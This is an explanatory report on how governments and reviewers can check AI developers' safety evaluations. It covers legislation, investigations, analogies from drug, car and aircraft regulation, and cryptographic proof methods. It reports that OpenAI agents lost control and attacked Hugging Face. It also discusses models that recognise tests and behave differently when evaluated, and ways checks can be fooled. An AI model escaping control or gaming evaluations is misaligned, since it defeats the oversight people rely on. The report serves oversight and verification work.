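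Congress had passed no AI law by mid-October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed on 23 July. Its five original cosponsors include Democrat Lori Trahan. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers.

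Anthropic has privately offered legislators its own draft bill, which would require covered developers to test their models, publish reports and submit to regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

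Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. This would prevent a company from withholding the worst findings. But the duty covers only a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. An evaluator who found that a developer had used a broken tool, or reported only the best of five tests, might not have to report that within 72 hours.

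To halt the model, the government would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and only the Commerce Department could act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want uniform national standards too. A national law could spare companies from having to follow different state rules, but if it required only disclosure, it might also end Illinois' audits before the first one took place.

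Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported on 7 October that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a federal role in testing. Her proposal, so far a set of principles for legislation, is closer to the Commission's power to evaluate a model than to an audit.

November's elections improved the chances of such proposals, because Democrats won both the House and the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that incoming committee chairs had promised to investigate technology companies, but that the shape of AI policy was unclear. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress starts in January, so the FRONTIER Act's supporters would have to reintroduce it. The new majorities could issue subpoenas much sooner than they could pass a law.

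### Investigations and lawsuits

Investigators can subpoena material that no disclosure law covers, such as emails about an embarrassing result or records of a test the company never reported. They can also question staff under oath. But investigations usually start after something has gone wrong, and a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to answer narrowly.

An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and can ask a court to enforce its demands. It generally keeps what it receives confidential, so officials could learn a great deal from the inquiry without any result becoming public.

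Legal compulsion can be slow, as California's experience with OpenAI shows. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). His office says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

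Bonta sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, as quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), OpenAI had answered with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If this is accurate, the state had received little more in the four months after the attack than a member of the public could find.

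OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He also said the lawsuit seemed to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

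California's lawsuit against OpenAI rests on legal grounds older than any AI law. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and of unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state may have chosen these grounds partly because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Bonta is also relying on OpenAI's own promises, which he calls deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones.

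If the case goes ahead, both sides can demand evidence from each other, and a judge can settle disputes over what OpenAI must produce. The company can ask the court to seal sensitive records. California's lawyers and experts might then read transcripts that neither the public nor rival developers could see. A settlement could end the case before they read them, unless the state makes access a condition of settling.

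Anthropic's public share listing in November adds to the legal risk it faces if it misdescribes its tests. American securities law punishes materially misleading statements to investors, which can include statements about safety. The law doesn't require a company to publish every evaluation, but shareholders who sue over a false claim may obtain the records behind it.

### The British request for METR's report

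Legislators can also ask for private evidence without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Liam Byrne chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in the House of Commons. On 27 November he wrote to Pip White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, asking for the unredacted version of METR's 5 November report on how fast AI was accelerating the company's research.

Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* that Byrne asked for the full report or another way to see the missing material, and for the reasons behind each redaction. The article appeared on 29 November, and the deadline for a reply was 4 December.

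Anthropic received METR's full text on 22 October, two weeks before publication. Faisal reported that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks, indicators of progress in algorithms, and forecasts of how future models would perform.

Byrne's request for reasons could be useful even if Anthropic refuses to hand over the evidence. The company could explain why a forecast was sensitive without revealing the number. Legislators could then see whether it had a separate reason for each redaction or had applied one general reason to most of the report.

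Commons committees normally publish the evidence they receive, and Anthropic will not want its research methods on Parliament's website. The letter's second option, access by another route, avoids this problem. Members could read the passages in a secure room, with an AISI adviser to help them judge METR's estimate. They would have to agree in advance on what they could say afterwards, or they would be in the same position as American legislators who attend classified briefings.

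A Commons committee can order people in Britain to produce documents, and the House can treat a refusal as contempt. This threat is weak because the House hasn't fined anyone since the seventeenth century. Much of the evidence is also probably in California, outside the committee's jurisdiction. The committee can apply more pressure through publicity, especially to a company that has just sold shares and says it supports outside scrutiny.

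The committee already wanted stronger powers for the government. In September it called Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to a hearing on 13 October. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that one subject was whether firms should have to submit models for independent testing before release. The companies told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them.

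On 18 November the committee recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* lists the ten gaps the committee found in British safeguards, including the lack of legal access to models and of independent verification of developers' claims. The committee wants a new regulator that could require such verification, pause risky training and block a release. AISI would remain separate and supply technical evidence. Its staff could then report an awkward result without also having to decide whether to stop a product.

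Prime Minister Andy Burnham has endorsed some of the aims. On 30 November he named four "guardrails" for AI, including transparency towards governments and the public, and oversight by independent experts, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. He wants an international agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027. Waiting for that agreement would leave AISI dependent on invitations for at least another year unless Parliament acts first.

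### Cost, leaks and paperwork

Developers and some legislators object that such laws are expensive. An audit itself costs little for the companies these laws mainly target. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit costs at most about $600,000, or 0.12 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. Delaying a release could cost much more, as could separate audits under slightly different rules in several states. States can avoid this duplication by accepting each other's audits, or Congress can prevent it by setting a national standard at least as demanding as theirs.

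Leaks are a more serious worry. Showing secrets to a few officials is less risky than publishing them, but governments get hacked too. Burnham disclosed in November that attackers using AI tools had disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions.

Regulators can limit the damage from a security breach by holding less material. A regulator could keep a list of every test, choose transcripts at random and read them on the developer's computers. An attacker who broke into the regulator's systems would find the list but none of the transcripts. This would also suit offices with few staff, since they wouldn't have to store or sort thousands of files they may never read.

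The hardest objection to answer is that audits turn into paperwork. A company could hire a friendly firm to confirm that its committees had met and its reports carried the right signatures. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the outcome. A developer could still replace a strict evaluator, just as Gujarat's plants could replace their pollution auditors.

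Laws can reduce this problem by requiring someone other than the developer to assign and pay the auditor, and by requiring the auditor to examine a random sample of test records. Enforcing these laws also takes an official who can recognise a poor audit. The US government's testing center receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget. A moderately demanding audit costs $1 million or more, so repeating ten of them would use up the center's entire annual budget.

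## How do regulators of drugs, cars and aircraft check private test data?

Governments have let companies test their own drugs, cars and aircraft for decades, and have learned from some failures how to check the results. Antidepressant trials, Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX show which checks found faults, which missed them, and how much of this experience AI regulators can use.

### Antidepressant trials

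A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States runs or pays for the trials itself. It must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving an unapproved drug to people. It later submits data on each patient as well as the averages, so the agency's statisticians can redo the analysis. FDA inspectors also visit some of the clinics and compare the original medical records with the company's data. A reviewer of AI evaluations would be in a similar position if they had a list of every run, all the transcripts and a way to check that these were genuine.

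Doctors see much less trial data than regulators because they rely on what journals publish. *In the Literature* (2009) recounts a hypothetical worst case from 1979, in which journals publish only the 5 percent of studies that found an effect by chance. Few people at the time could estimate how many studies went unpublished.

Erick Turner, a former FDA reviewer, and his colleagues later used the agency's records to count how many antidepressant trials had been published. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), they searched for journal articles matching the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

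| FDA's view of the result | Trials | What appeared in journals |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 published; 1 unpublished |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 22 unpublished; 11 presented as positive; 3 reported without a positive slant |

The journal articles covered 51 trials and made 48 of them (94 percent) seem positive. Of the trials in the FDA's record, 51 percent were positive. The articles also made the drugs look 32 percent more effective overall than the FDA's data did, with a range of 11 to 69 percent for individual drugs. In The Carlat Report's *Understanding antidepressant research*, Turner gave the average benefit over a placebo as 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data.

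A complete list of trials would have revealed the 23 missing ones, but it wouldn't have corrected the 11 that journals presented as positive. A reader who had the list but believed every article would have counted 48 positive trials out of 74, or 65 percent. Reaching the 51 percent figure required checking the results themselves. The FDA could find the missing trials and check the results because companies had registered the trials with it. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* adds that the agency's review leaves less room for companies to manipulate the analysis.

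Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back manuscripts or journals had rejected them. Psychiatric News pointed out that the FDA had seen the unpublished trials and still approved every drug, and that each drug beat a placebo in the combined data.

The size of the problem also varies. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* found that 4 of 24 trials were unpublished, and that journals exaggerated the drugs' benefit only slightly, which could be due to chance. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the antidepressant study under the same title and found some improvement. Journals transparently reported 47 percent of the negative trials of newer antidepressants, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs, and the exaggeration fell to 0.05 standard deviations.

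A regulator can know about a bad result without the public learning of it. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used FDA files on six antidepressants, requested under freedom of information law. The files lacked the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had shown no statistically significant benefit. Confidential filings about AI models could likewise leave the public unaware of bad results, even if the regulator used the filings well.

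AI regulators could copy the FDA's main tools by requiring developers to register tests in advance and hand over the transcripts. Registration would be harder to enforce for AI tests than for drug trials. A company would have trouble hiding a trial that needs clinics, doctors and hundreds of patients, but a developer could run a test overnight on its own computers without reporting it.

Drugs are also easier to study than AI models. Researchers testing an antidepressant measure depression on standard rating scales and compare the drug with a placebo, and the approved pill keeps the same ingredients for years. The FDA can also keep a drug off the market until the company answers its questions, whereas neither the United States nor the EU requires a regulator's approval before a developer releases a model.

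### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Carmakers also run most of their own emissions tests. In the official American test, the car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. About 500,000 Volkswagen and Audi diesel cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years had software that recognised this test. According to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2016), the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the official test, the car switched to what Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", which met the legal limits. The rest of the time it used a "road calibration" that weakened the emission controls.

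Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap unintentionally while testing diesel cars on American roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. According to slides by one of the researchers, Thiruvengadam (2019), the group wanted to show European legislators that low emissions of nitrogen oxides were feasible. The project was cheap, with an award that Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put at about $69,000.

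In spring 2013, the team fitted three cars with portable equipment that measured the exhaust during ordinary driving. It also took two of the cars to the laboratory of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results below in grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. The legal limit was 0.043.

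| Conditions | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official laboratory test | 0.022 | 0.016 | Not tested |
| Motorway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles city streets | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Mountain road | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |

Car A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit on the road, depending on the route, and car B 5 to 20 times. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified both as Volkswagens.

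Repeating the official test would not have exposed the problem, because every repeat gave the software the same signals. More runs would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer. The team ran the test twice on car A and three times on car B, and both cars' averages were far below the limit.

The team also checked whether its portable equipment was at fault. During the official test of car B, the equipment measured 0.015 and the laboratory measured 0.018, so the portable readings were slightly low, if anything. None of the cars showed a fault code, and the road tests began with warm engines, which normally emit less.

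Thompson and colleagues still didn't accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested innocent explanations for car B, such as an undersized catalyst or a setting that saved exhaust-cleaning fluid, and warned against generalizing from three cars. This caution was reasonable, because a large gap between laboratory and road emissions is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish the cause. Car C also emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain road, while staying near or below it on most other routes.

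Regulators had to find the cause, which took more than a year. The university submitted its report in May 2014, and Volkswagen's engineers admitted to CARB in September 2015 that they had used a "defeat device". According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the admission came after regulators demanded an explanation, and the cars' emissions were up to 40 times the standard.

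American law requires a carmaker to list every feature that could weaken the emission controls and to justify each one. Leaving one out is a violation even if no one has measured the car's pollution. The carmaker also needs a new certificate for each model year before it can sell the cars.

The regulators then changed their own tests. According to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015), the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told carmakers that it was adding checks designed to find defeat devices. California gave a similar warning on 25 September. By 2 November, CARB (2015) had written to Volkswagen about evidence of another defeat device in cars with larger, 3.0-litre engines. The Justice Department's complaint traces those cars back to the 2009 model year, so the new checks had taken under six weeks to find evidence that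 the standard test had missed for years.

AI models can also recognise tests, perhaps without having been programmed to. Regulators could therefore copy the road test by comparing a model's behaviour in evaluations with records of its ordinary use. They could also vary their own tests without telling developers how.

A road test for AI would be harder to carry out. Volkswagen's cars polluted on nearly every trip, so a few drives were enough to reveal it, but a model might do something dangerous only once in thousands of tasks. The law sets no limit for deception as it does for car emissions, so people would argue about whether it mattered that a model behaved differently in tests and in ordinary use. Anyone can attach a meter to a car, but the developer holds the records of how people use its model, which contain customers' private information. Before release, reviewers could study only the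 ordinary work the model does inside the company.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft makers' employees do some of its certification work. These employees stay on the company's payroll but are supposed to represent the agency. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing had come to certify 96 percent of the 737 MAX's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the employees who represented the FAA felt "undue pressure" from management, and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

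In each crash, false readings from a single sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, flight-control software that automatically pushed the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It later extended the software to lower speeds, where pilots were far more likely to encounter it, and let it move the tail further.

The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed did not know that Boeing had extended the MCAS software to work at lower speeds. The group agreed to leave MCAS out of its report on the aircraft, so the pilots' manuals didn't explain it. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived this group. According to the settlement, other Boeing staff had told a different part of the FAA about the change. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

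The official inquiries blamed the FAA as well as Boeing. An international panel of aviation authorities found in October 2019 that Boeing had not assessed MCAS as a complete function in its certification documents. In September 2020, the House transportation committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA. Congress passed a law that year to limit self-certification of critical systems and protect whistleblowers.

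Brundage and colleagues conclude from the case that AI auditors must be independent third parties. The survey results support this, since employees who fear their managers are less likely to inspect well. But independence alone might not have caught the MCAS problem, because an outside expert given the old description of the software could have approved it, as the FAA's training group did. Delegation can't be the whole explanation either, because it had existed for decades while commercial aviation built an exceptional safety record.

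A more specific lesson is that a developer should have to tell everyone who relied on a review if it later gives the model new tools or lets it work for longer without supervision. It should also send the same description to each government office, because officials can't understand the whole risk if each office has been told about a different part of it.

Aviation regulators have advantages that AI regulators lack. Engineers can estimate how often a sensor will fail and predict how the aircraft will respond, but nobody can reliably do this for a model's decisions. Aircraft designs change slowly, and authorities can ground every aircraft of the same design after a crash. Crashes are also obvious, and flight recorders help investigators find the cause, but a model that weakened a company's security might leave no such evidence.

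### How far does the comparison hold?

The table lists four conditions that helped regulators in these industries, or whose absence hurt them, alongside the situation for AI in late 2026.

| Condition | Drugs | Cars | Aircraft | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | Symptom scores compared with a placebo | Grams of pollutant per kilometre | Design rules and failure analysis | None for most dangers |
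| Stable product | Yes | Mostly, within a model year | Yes, but Boeing changed MCAS during development | No; updates can come within weeks |
| Legal power | FDA can refuse approval | EPA can refuse a certificate | FAA can refuse certification or ground aircraft | EU can demand records and test models; American testing is voluntary |
| Skilled staff | The agency's own doctors and statisticians | The agencies' own laboratories | Heavy reliance on Boeing's employees | A few government teams and nonprofits |

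Brundage and colleagues' comparison with other industries draws mainly on food and consumer products, aviation and similar engineering, hackers hired to test computer systems, and financial auditing. They argue that private auditors should do most of the auditing under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to match private salaries and keep technical experts. The FAA's dependence on Boeing supports their concern about government expertise.

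Drug regulation, which the paper mentions only briefly, is a counterexample. The FDA's own staff reanalyse companies' data, and the antidepressant study was possible because the agency held a fuller record than anyone outside the companies. But the FDA took decades to build this capacity, and AI regulators may not have that long. Brundage and colleagues note that approval before sale became compulsory only after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and that the thalidomide disaster led to the requirement that drugs be effective.

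The Volkswagen case supports dividing the work between outside researchers and regulators. Researchers with a small grant found the discrepancy, but only regulators could make the company explain it. Private AI reviewers may be just as good at finding discrepancies, but unless the law requires developers to answer, the reviewers might not get an explanation before the next model comes out.

These cases can't show how often such checks fail, because we know only about the ones where someone eventually found the fault. AI regulators most lack a reliable measure of whether a model will deceive its developer, which these cases can't provide either. A legislature can give an agency access to records and pay for more staff, but it can't create that measure by law. Until researchers develop one, two competent reviewers could study the same records and disagree about whether the model passed.

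## Can a result be verified without revealing the model?

Regulators can test a car or a pill in their own laboratories. AI developers are much less willing to hand over a private model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine its answers, because anyone who copies them has the model. A government with a classified test may be just as unwilling to show the developer its questions.

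A reviewer wants evidence that the reported result came from running the stated test on the stated model. Some techniques can provide part of this evidence without revealing the model weights or the test questions.

### Fingerprinting the test plan

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find another file with the same fingerprint. A developer can therefore publish the fingerprint of a test plan before the test and keep the plan secret.

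Suppose the invented developer writes its plan on 1 March. The plan lists the hacking tasks and keeps the threshold of 50 percent. A task counts as solved if the model finds the flag at least once in ten attempts. Staff add a long random number to the file so that outsiders can't work out the wording by testing guesses against the fingerprint. They give the fingerprint to a regulator, which records the date.

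The model solves 62 percent of the tasks, which is above the threshold. If staff now prefer to report that it succeeded in 38 percent of attempts, they have to change the plan. The reviewer receives the changed plan and the random number after the test, recomputes the fingerprint, and finds that it doesn't match the one from 1 March.

| What the developer does | Does the fingerprint expose it? |
|---|---|
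| Changes the scoring rule after seeing the results | Yes |
| Drops hard tasks or raises the threshold | Yes |
| Tests a different version of the model | Only if the plan identifies the version and the reviewer can check which one ran |
| Runs the test first and lodges the plan afterwards | No |
| Runs another test that the plan never mentions | No |
| Uses a tool that crashes in 60 attempts | No |

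The most serious gap is that a developer can leave tests out of the plan. It could run five variants in private, write a plan for the one the model passed, and lodge only that plan. If it lodged all five plans and later revealed one, the regulator would at least know to ask about the other four.

A developer can also fingerprint each of the 500 transcripts, combine the fingerprints in pairs, and keep combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint remains, which it publishes. If the reviewer later asks for 24 random transcripts, the developer supplies each with the nine other fingerprints that link it to the published one. The developer can't rewrite a transcript after learning that the reviewer chose it, though it could have falsified the transcript before publishing the fingerprint. An ordinary computer can do all of this very quickly.

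### Secure hardware

A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the developer followed its plan. Secure hardware can provide some of that evidence through "attestation", a signed statement of which software a machine is running. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes one design, which the company called an early sketch:

1. As the machine starts, a security chip measures each stage and produces a hash of the final result.
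2. A separate key server compares this hash with the one it expects from approved software.
3. If they match, the key server releases the keys that decrypt the model's weights.
4. A small trusted program decrypts the weights, passes work to the AI chips and returns encrypted answers.

Anthropic wanted to protect its weights and its customers' data, but a reviewer could use a similar design for an evaluation. The approved software would include the test and the scoring program, and the machine would sign the score along with the hash. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop that the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held in May, mentions a similar proposal from Koen van der Veen of OpenMined. Under his proposal, developers wouldn't share their models with auditors or see the auditors' private tests. This would suit UK AISI, which asks developers not to log its questions.

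The reviewer has to trust the company that made the chip and whoever manages its keys. According to the workshop summary, these systems usually offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This is a problem for a review because the machine may be in the developer's own building. The summary also describes current versions as generally impractical for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

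Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation ties a check to particular graphics processors (GPUs) and doesn't extend to other AI chips such as TPUs and Trainium. Anthropic's design left physical security to its cloud providers, partly because methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established.

### Proving that a model gave an answer

Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip maker. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, a prototype that its staff built with researchers at universities and companies including EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that anyone can check quickly and that reveals nothing about a secret input, here the model's weights.

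The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. Razzaq (2026) reports in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that this step takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. After the model answers a prompt, a GPU computes a proof that those weights produced that answer. To check the proof, the reviewer needs only the fingerprint, the prompt, the answer and the proof itself.

Checking is quick because the reviewer doesn't repeat the calculation. In this family of proofs, the developer encodes the record of the calculation so that an error anywhere in it would change much of the encoded version. The reviewer then examines a small number of random positions and is almost certain to notice a false record.

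Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a single H100 GPU proved about 110 tokens a second, and that checking one request took 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Producing the proofs took 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally.

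The table compares this with other systems. The times are only a rough guide, because the hardware and the exact claims differ.

| System | Model | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds | 183 kB |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick | 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens | Not given |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | About a minute for a single 1,024-token request; 9 seconds each in large batches | 18.78 MB |
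| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds | 8 MB |

FlashProve is already fast enough for some evaluations. A multiple-choice test with 1,000 short questions would take one GPU about 2.6 hours to prove and would produce about 19 GB of proofs. The reviewer could check them all in under five hours.

FlashProve could not prove the result of the invented hacking test. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists a limit of 1,024 tokens per request, while UK AISI has allowed models 2.5 million tokens for a single hacking task. If FlashProve could handle that length at its present speed, one attempt would take over six hours to prove. All 500 attempts would take one GPU more than four months, or 100 GPUs a day and a half. A large developer could afford that, so the length limit is a bigger obstacle than the cost.

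The model FlashProve can prove also differs from the one customers normally use. FlashProve works on a version that calculates in whole numbers and follows a fixed rule for choosing each token. Commercial services usually calculate with fractions, which they round slightly differently, and choose tokens partly at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number version's top choice at every position. Small rounding differences can change a word, so this doesn't suggest that anyone swapped the model. But a developer would have to run its evaluation on the whole-number version and then show separately that the released model behaves the same way.

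FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, and Infobae reports that the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its formal mathematical version and its working code describe the same system. The company called the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda", quoted in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. Anthropic had announced no plans to add FlashProve to its commercial services.

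Others are working on these limits. The start-up Attestable claims a limit of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, but Infobae notes that the company hasn't published its code. Song, an independent researcher, tries to remove the mismatch by checking random samples of the calculation that the service actually performs, with an allowance for rounding. In tests on five models, this method raised no false alarms across about 3.8 million pieces of honestly performed calculation.

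Sampling can miss small changes. If a provider corrupts half of the computation, each random sample has a 50 percent chance of missing it. The chance that 105 samples all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, so even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. But under Song's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. So far, Song's complete proofs cover much smaller models than Anthropic's.

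Methods that need less computation give up some secrecy or certainty. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that takes only milliseconds on Llama-2-7B because it reveals a small part of the calculation instead of proving all of it. The protocol relies on evidence that different models leave different traces, and a checker who doesn't have the weights must be given some of them as part of the proof.

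### Comparing the tested model with the released one

A reviewer can check whether the company released the model it tested by comparing the two models' answers. The reviewer sends both models the same prompts many times, counts how often each answer appears, and calculates whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to an ambiguous question 60 percent of the time and a cheaper replacement does so 50 percent of the time. The reviewer would need about 640 answers from each to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the swap, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the company used the replacement for only one request in ten, the service would answer "yes" 59 percent of the time, and the reviewer would need about 63,000 answers from both the tested model and the service. Better questions would reduce both numbers, but a difference one-tenth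 as large would still take about 100 times as many answers to detect. Song therefore considers occasional swaps undetectable from the text alone.

A difference in answers doesn't prove that the company changed the weights, because new instructions or filters can have the same effect. Matching answers are also limited evidence, since the company may have retrained the model on a subject that the prompts didn't cover. A dishonest company could recognise the reviewer's prompts and send them to the tested version, much as Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests. Researchers at the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, who are promoting their own alternative for open models, warn that providers can fool statistical checks.

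Evidence from inside the model is harder to fake. *TOPLOC* records small fingerprints of a model's internal calculations as it generates text, and another provider can check them with a fraction of the original computation. As Song points out, the checker needs the weights, so this works for open models or for a trusted body that holds a copy. Such a body could also rerun the prompts, but it would have to allow for small differences because GPUs can get different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

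### What a valid proof leaves open

If the invented developer had lodged its plan in advance, this time defining the score as the share of successful attempts, run the test on secure hardware, and proved every answer, the reviewer would know that the stated model found the flag in 190 of 500 attempts. But the total would still include the 60 crashes, because the proofs would correctly show that the model received an error message and responded to it. Song explicitly excludes the accuracy of outside tools' outputs from the system's guarantees.

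The reviewer also wouldn't know whether better elicitation would have raised the score, whether 50 percent was a sensible threshold, or whether the result supported the developer's claim of low risk. Proofs are most useful against false reports and swapped models. Most of the faults reviewers have found in developers' evaluations were weaknesses in the tests or the reasoning, which even a perfect proof would not have fixed.

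### Compared with a reviewer on site

A reviewer with a security clearance could look for these faults today by working in the developer's office, as METR's staff do at Anthropic, without the weights ever leaving the company's computers. This works for models of any size and tasks of any length. The reviewer could also judge claims that no proof could settle, such as METR's estimate that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration at Anthropic.

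When only a reviewer can see the confidential material, everyone else has to trust the reviewer, as readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic had to. Even a reviewer on site may have to trust the developer about which version of a model is running. A fingerprint of the weights, together with attestation, would help the reviewer check this.

Proofs have a clearer advantage when the two sides can't agree on a reviewer. Rival governments might each refuse to admit the other's inspectors to their data centres but accept a proof that reveals nothing about the weights. The AViD summary suggests adding sensors that measure power use, which give only a rough picture of what the chips are doing but reveal fewer commercial secrets. Proofs would also suit customers who want to check thousands of answers a day, because no company could invite enough reviewers to do that.

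For most evaluations in late 2026, an on-site review would reveal more than a cryptographic proof. Developers could still start filing hashes of their test plans now, so that reviewers would have a dated record to compare with the final report.
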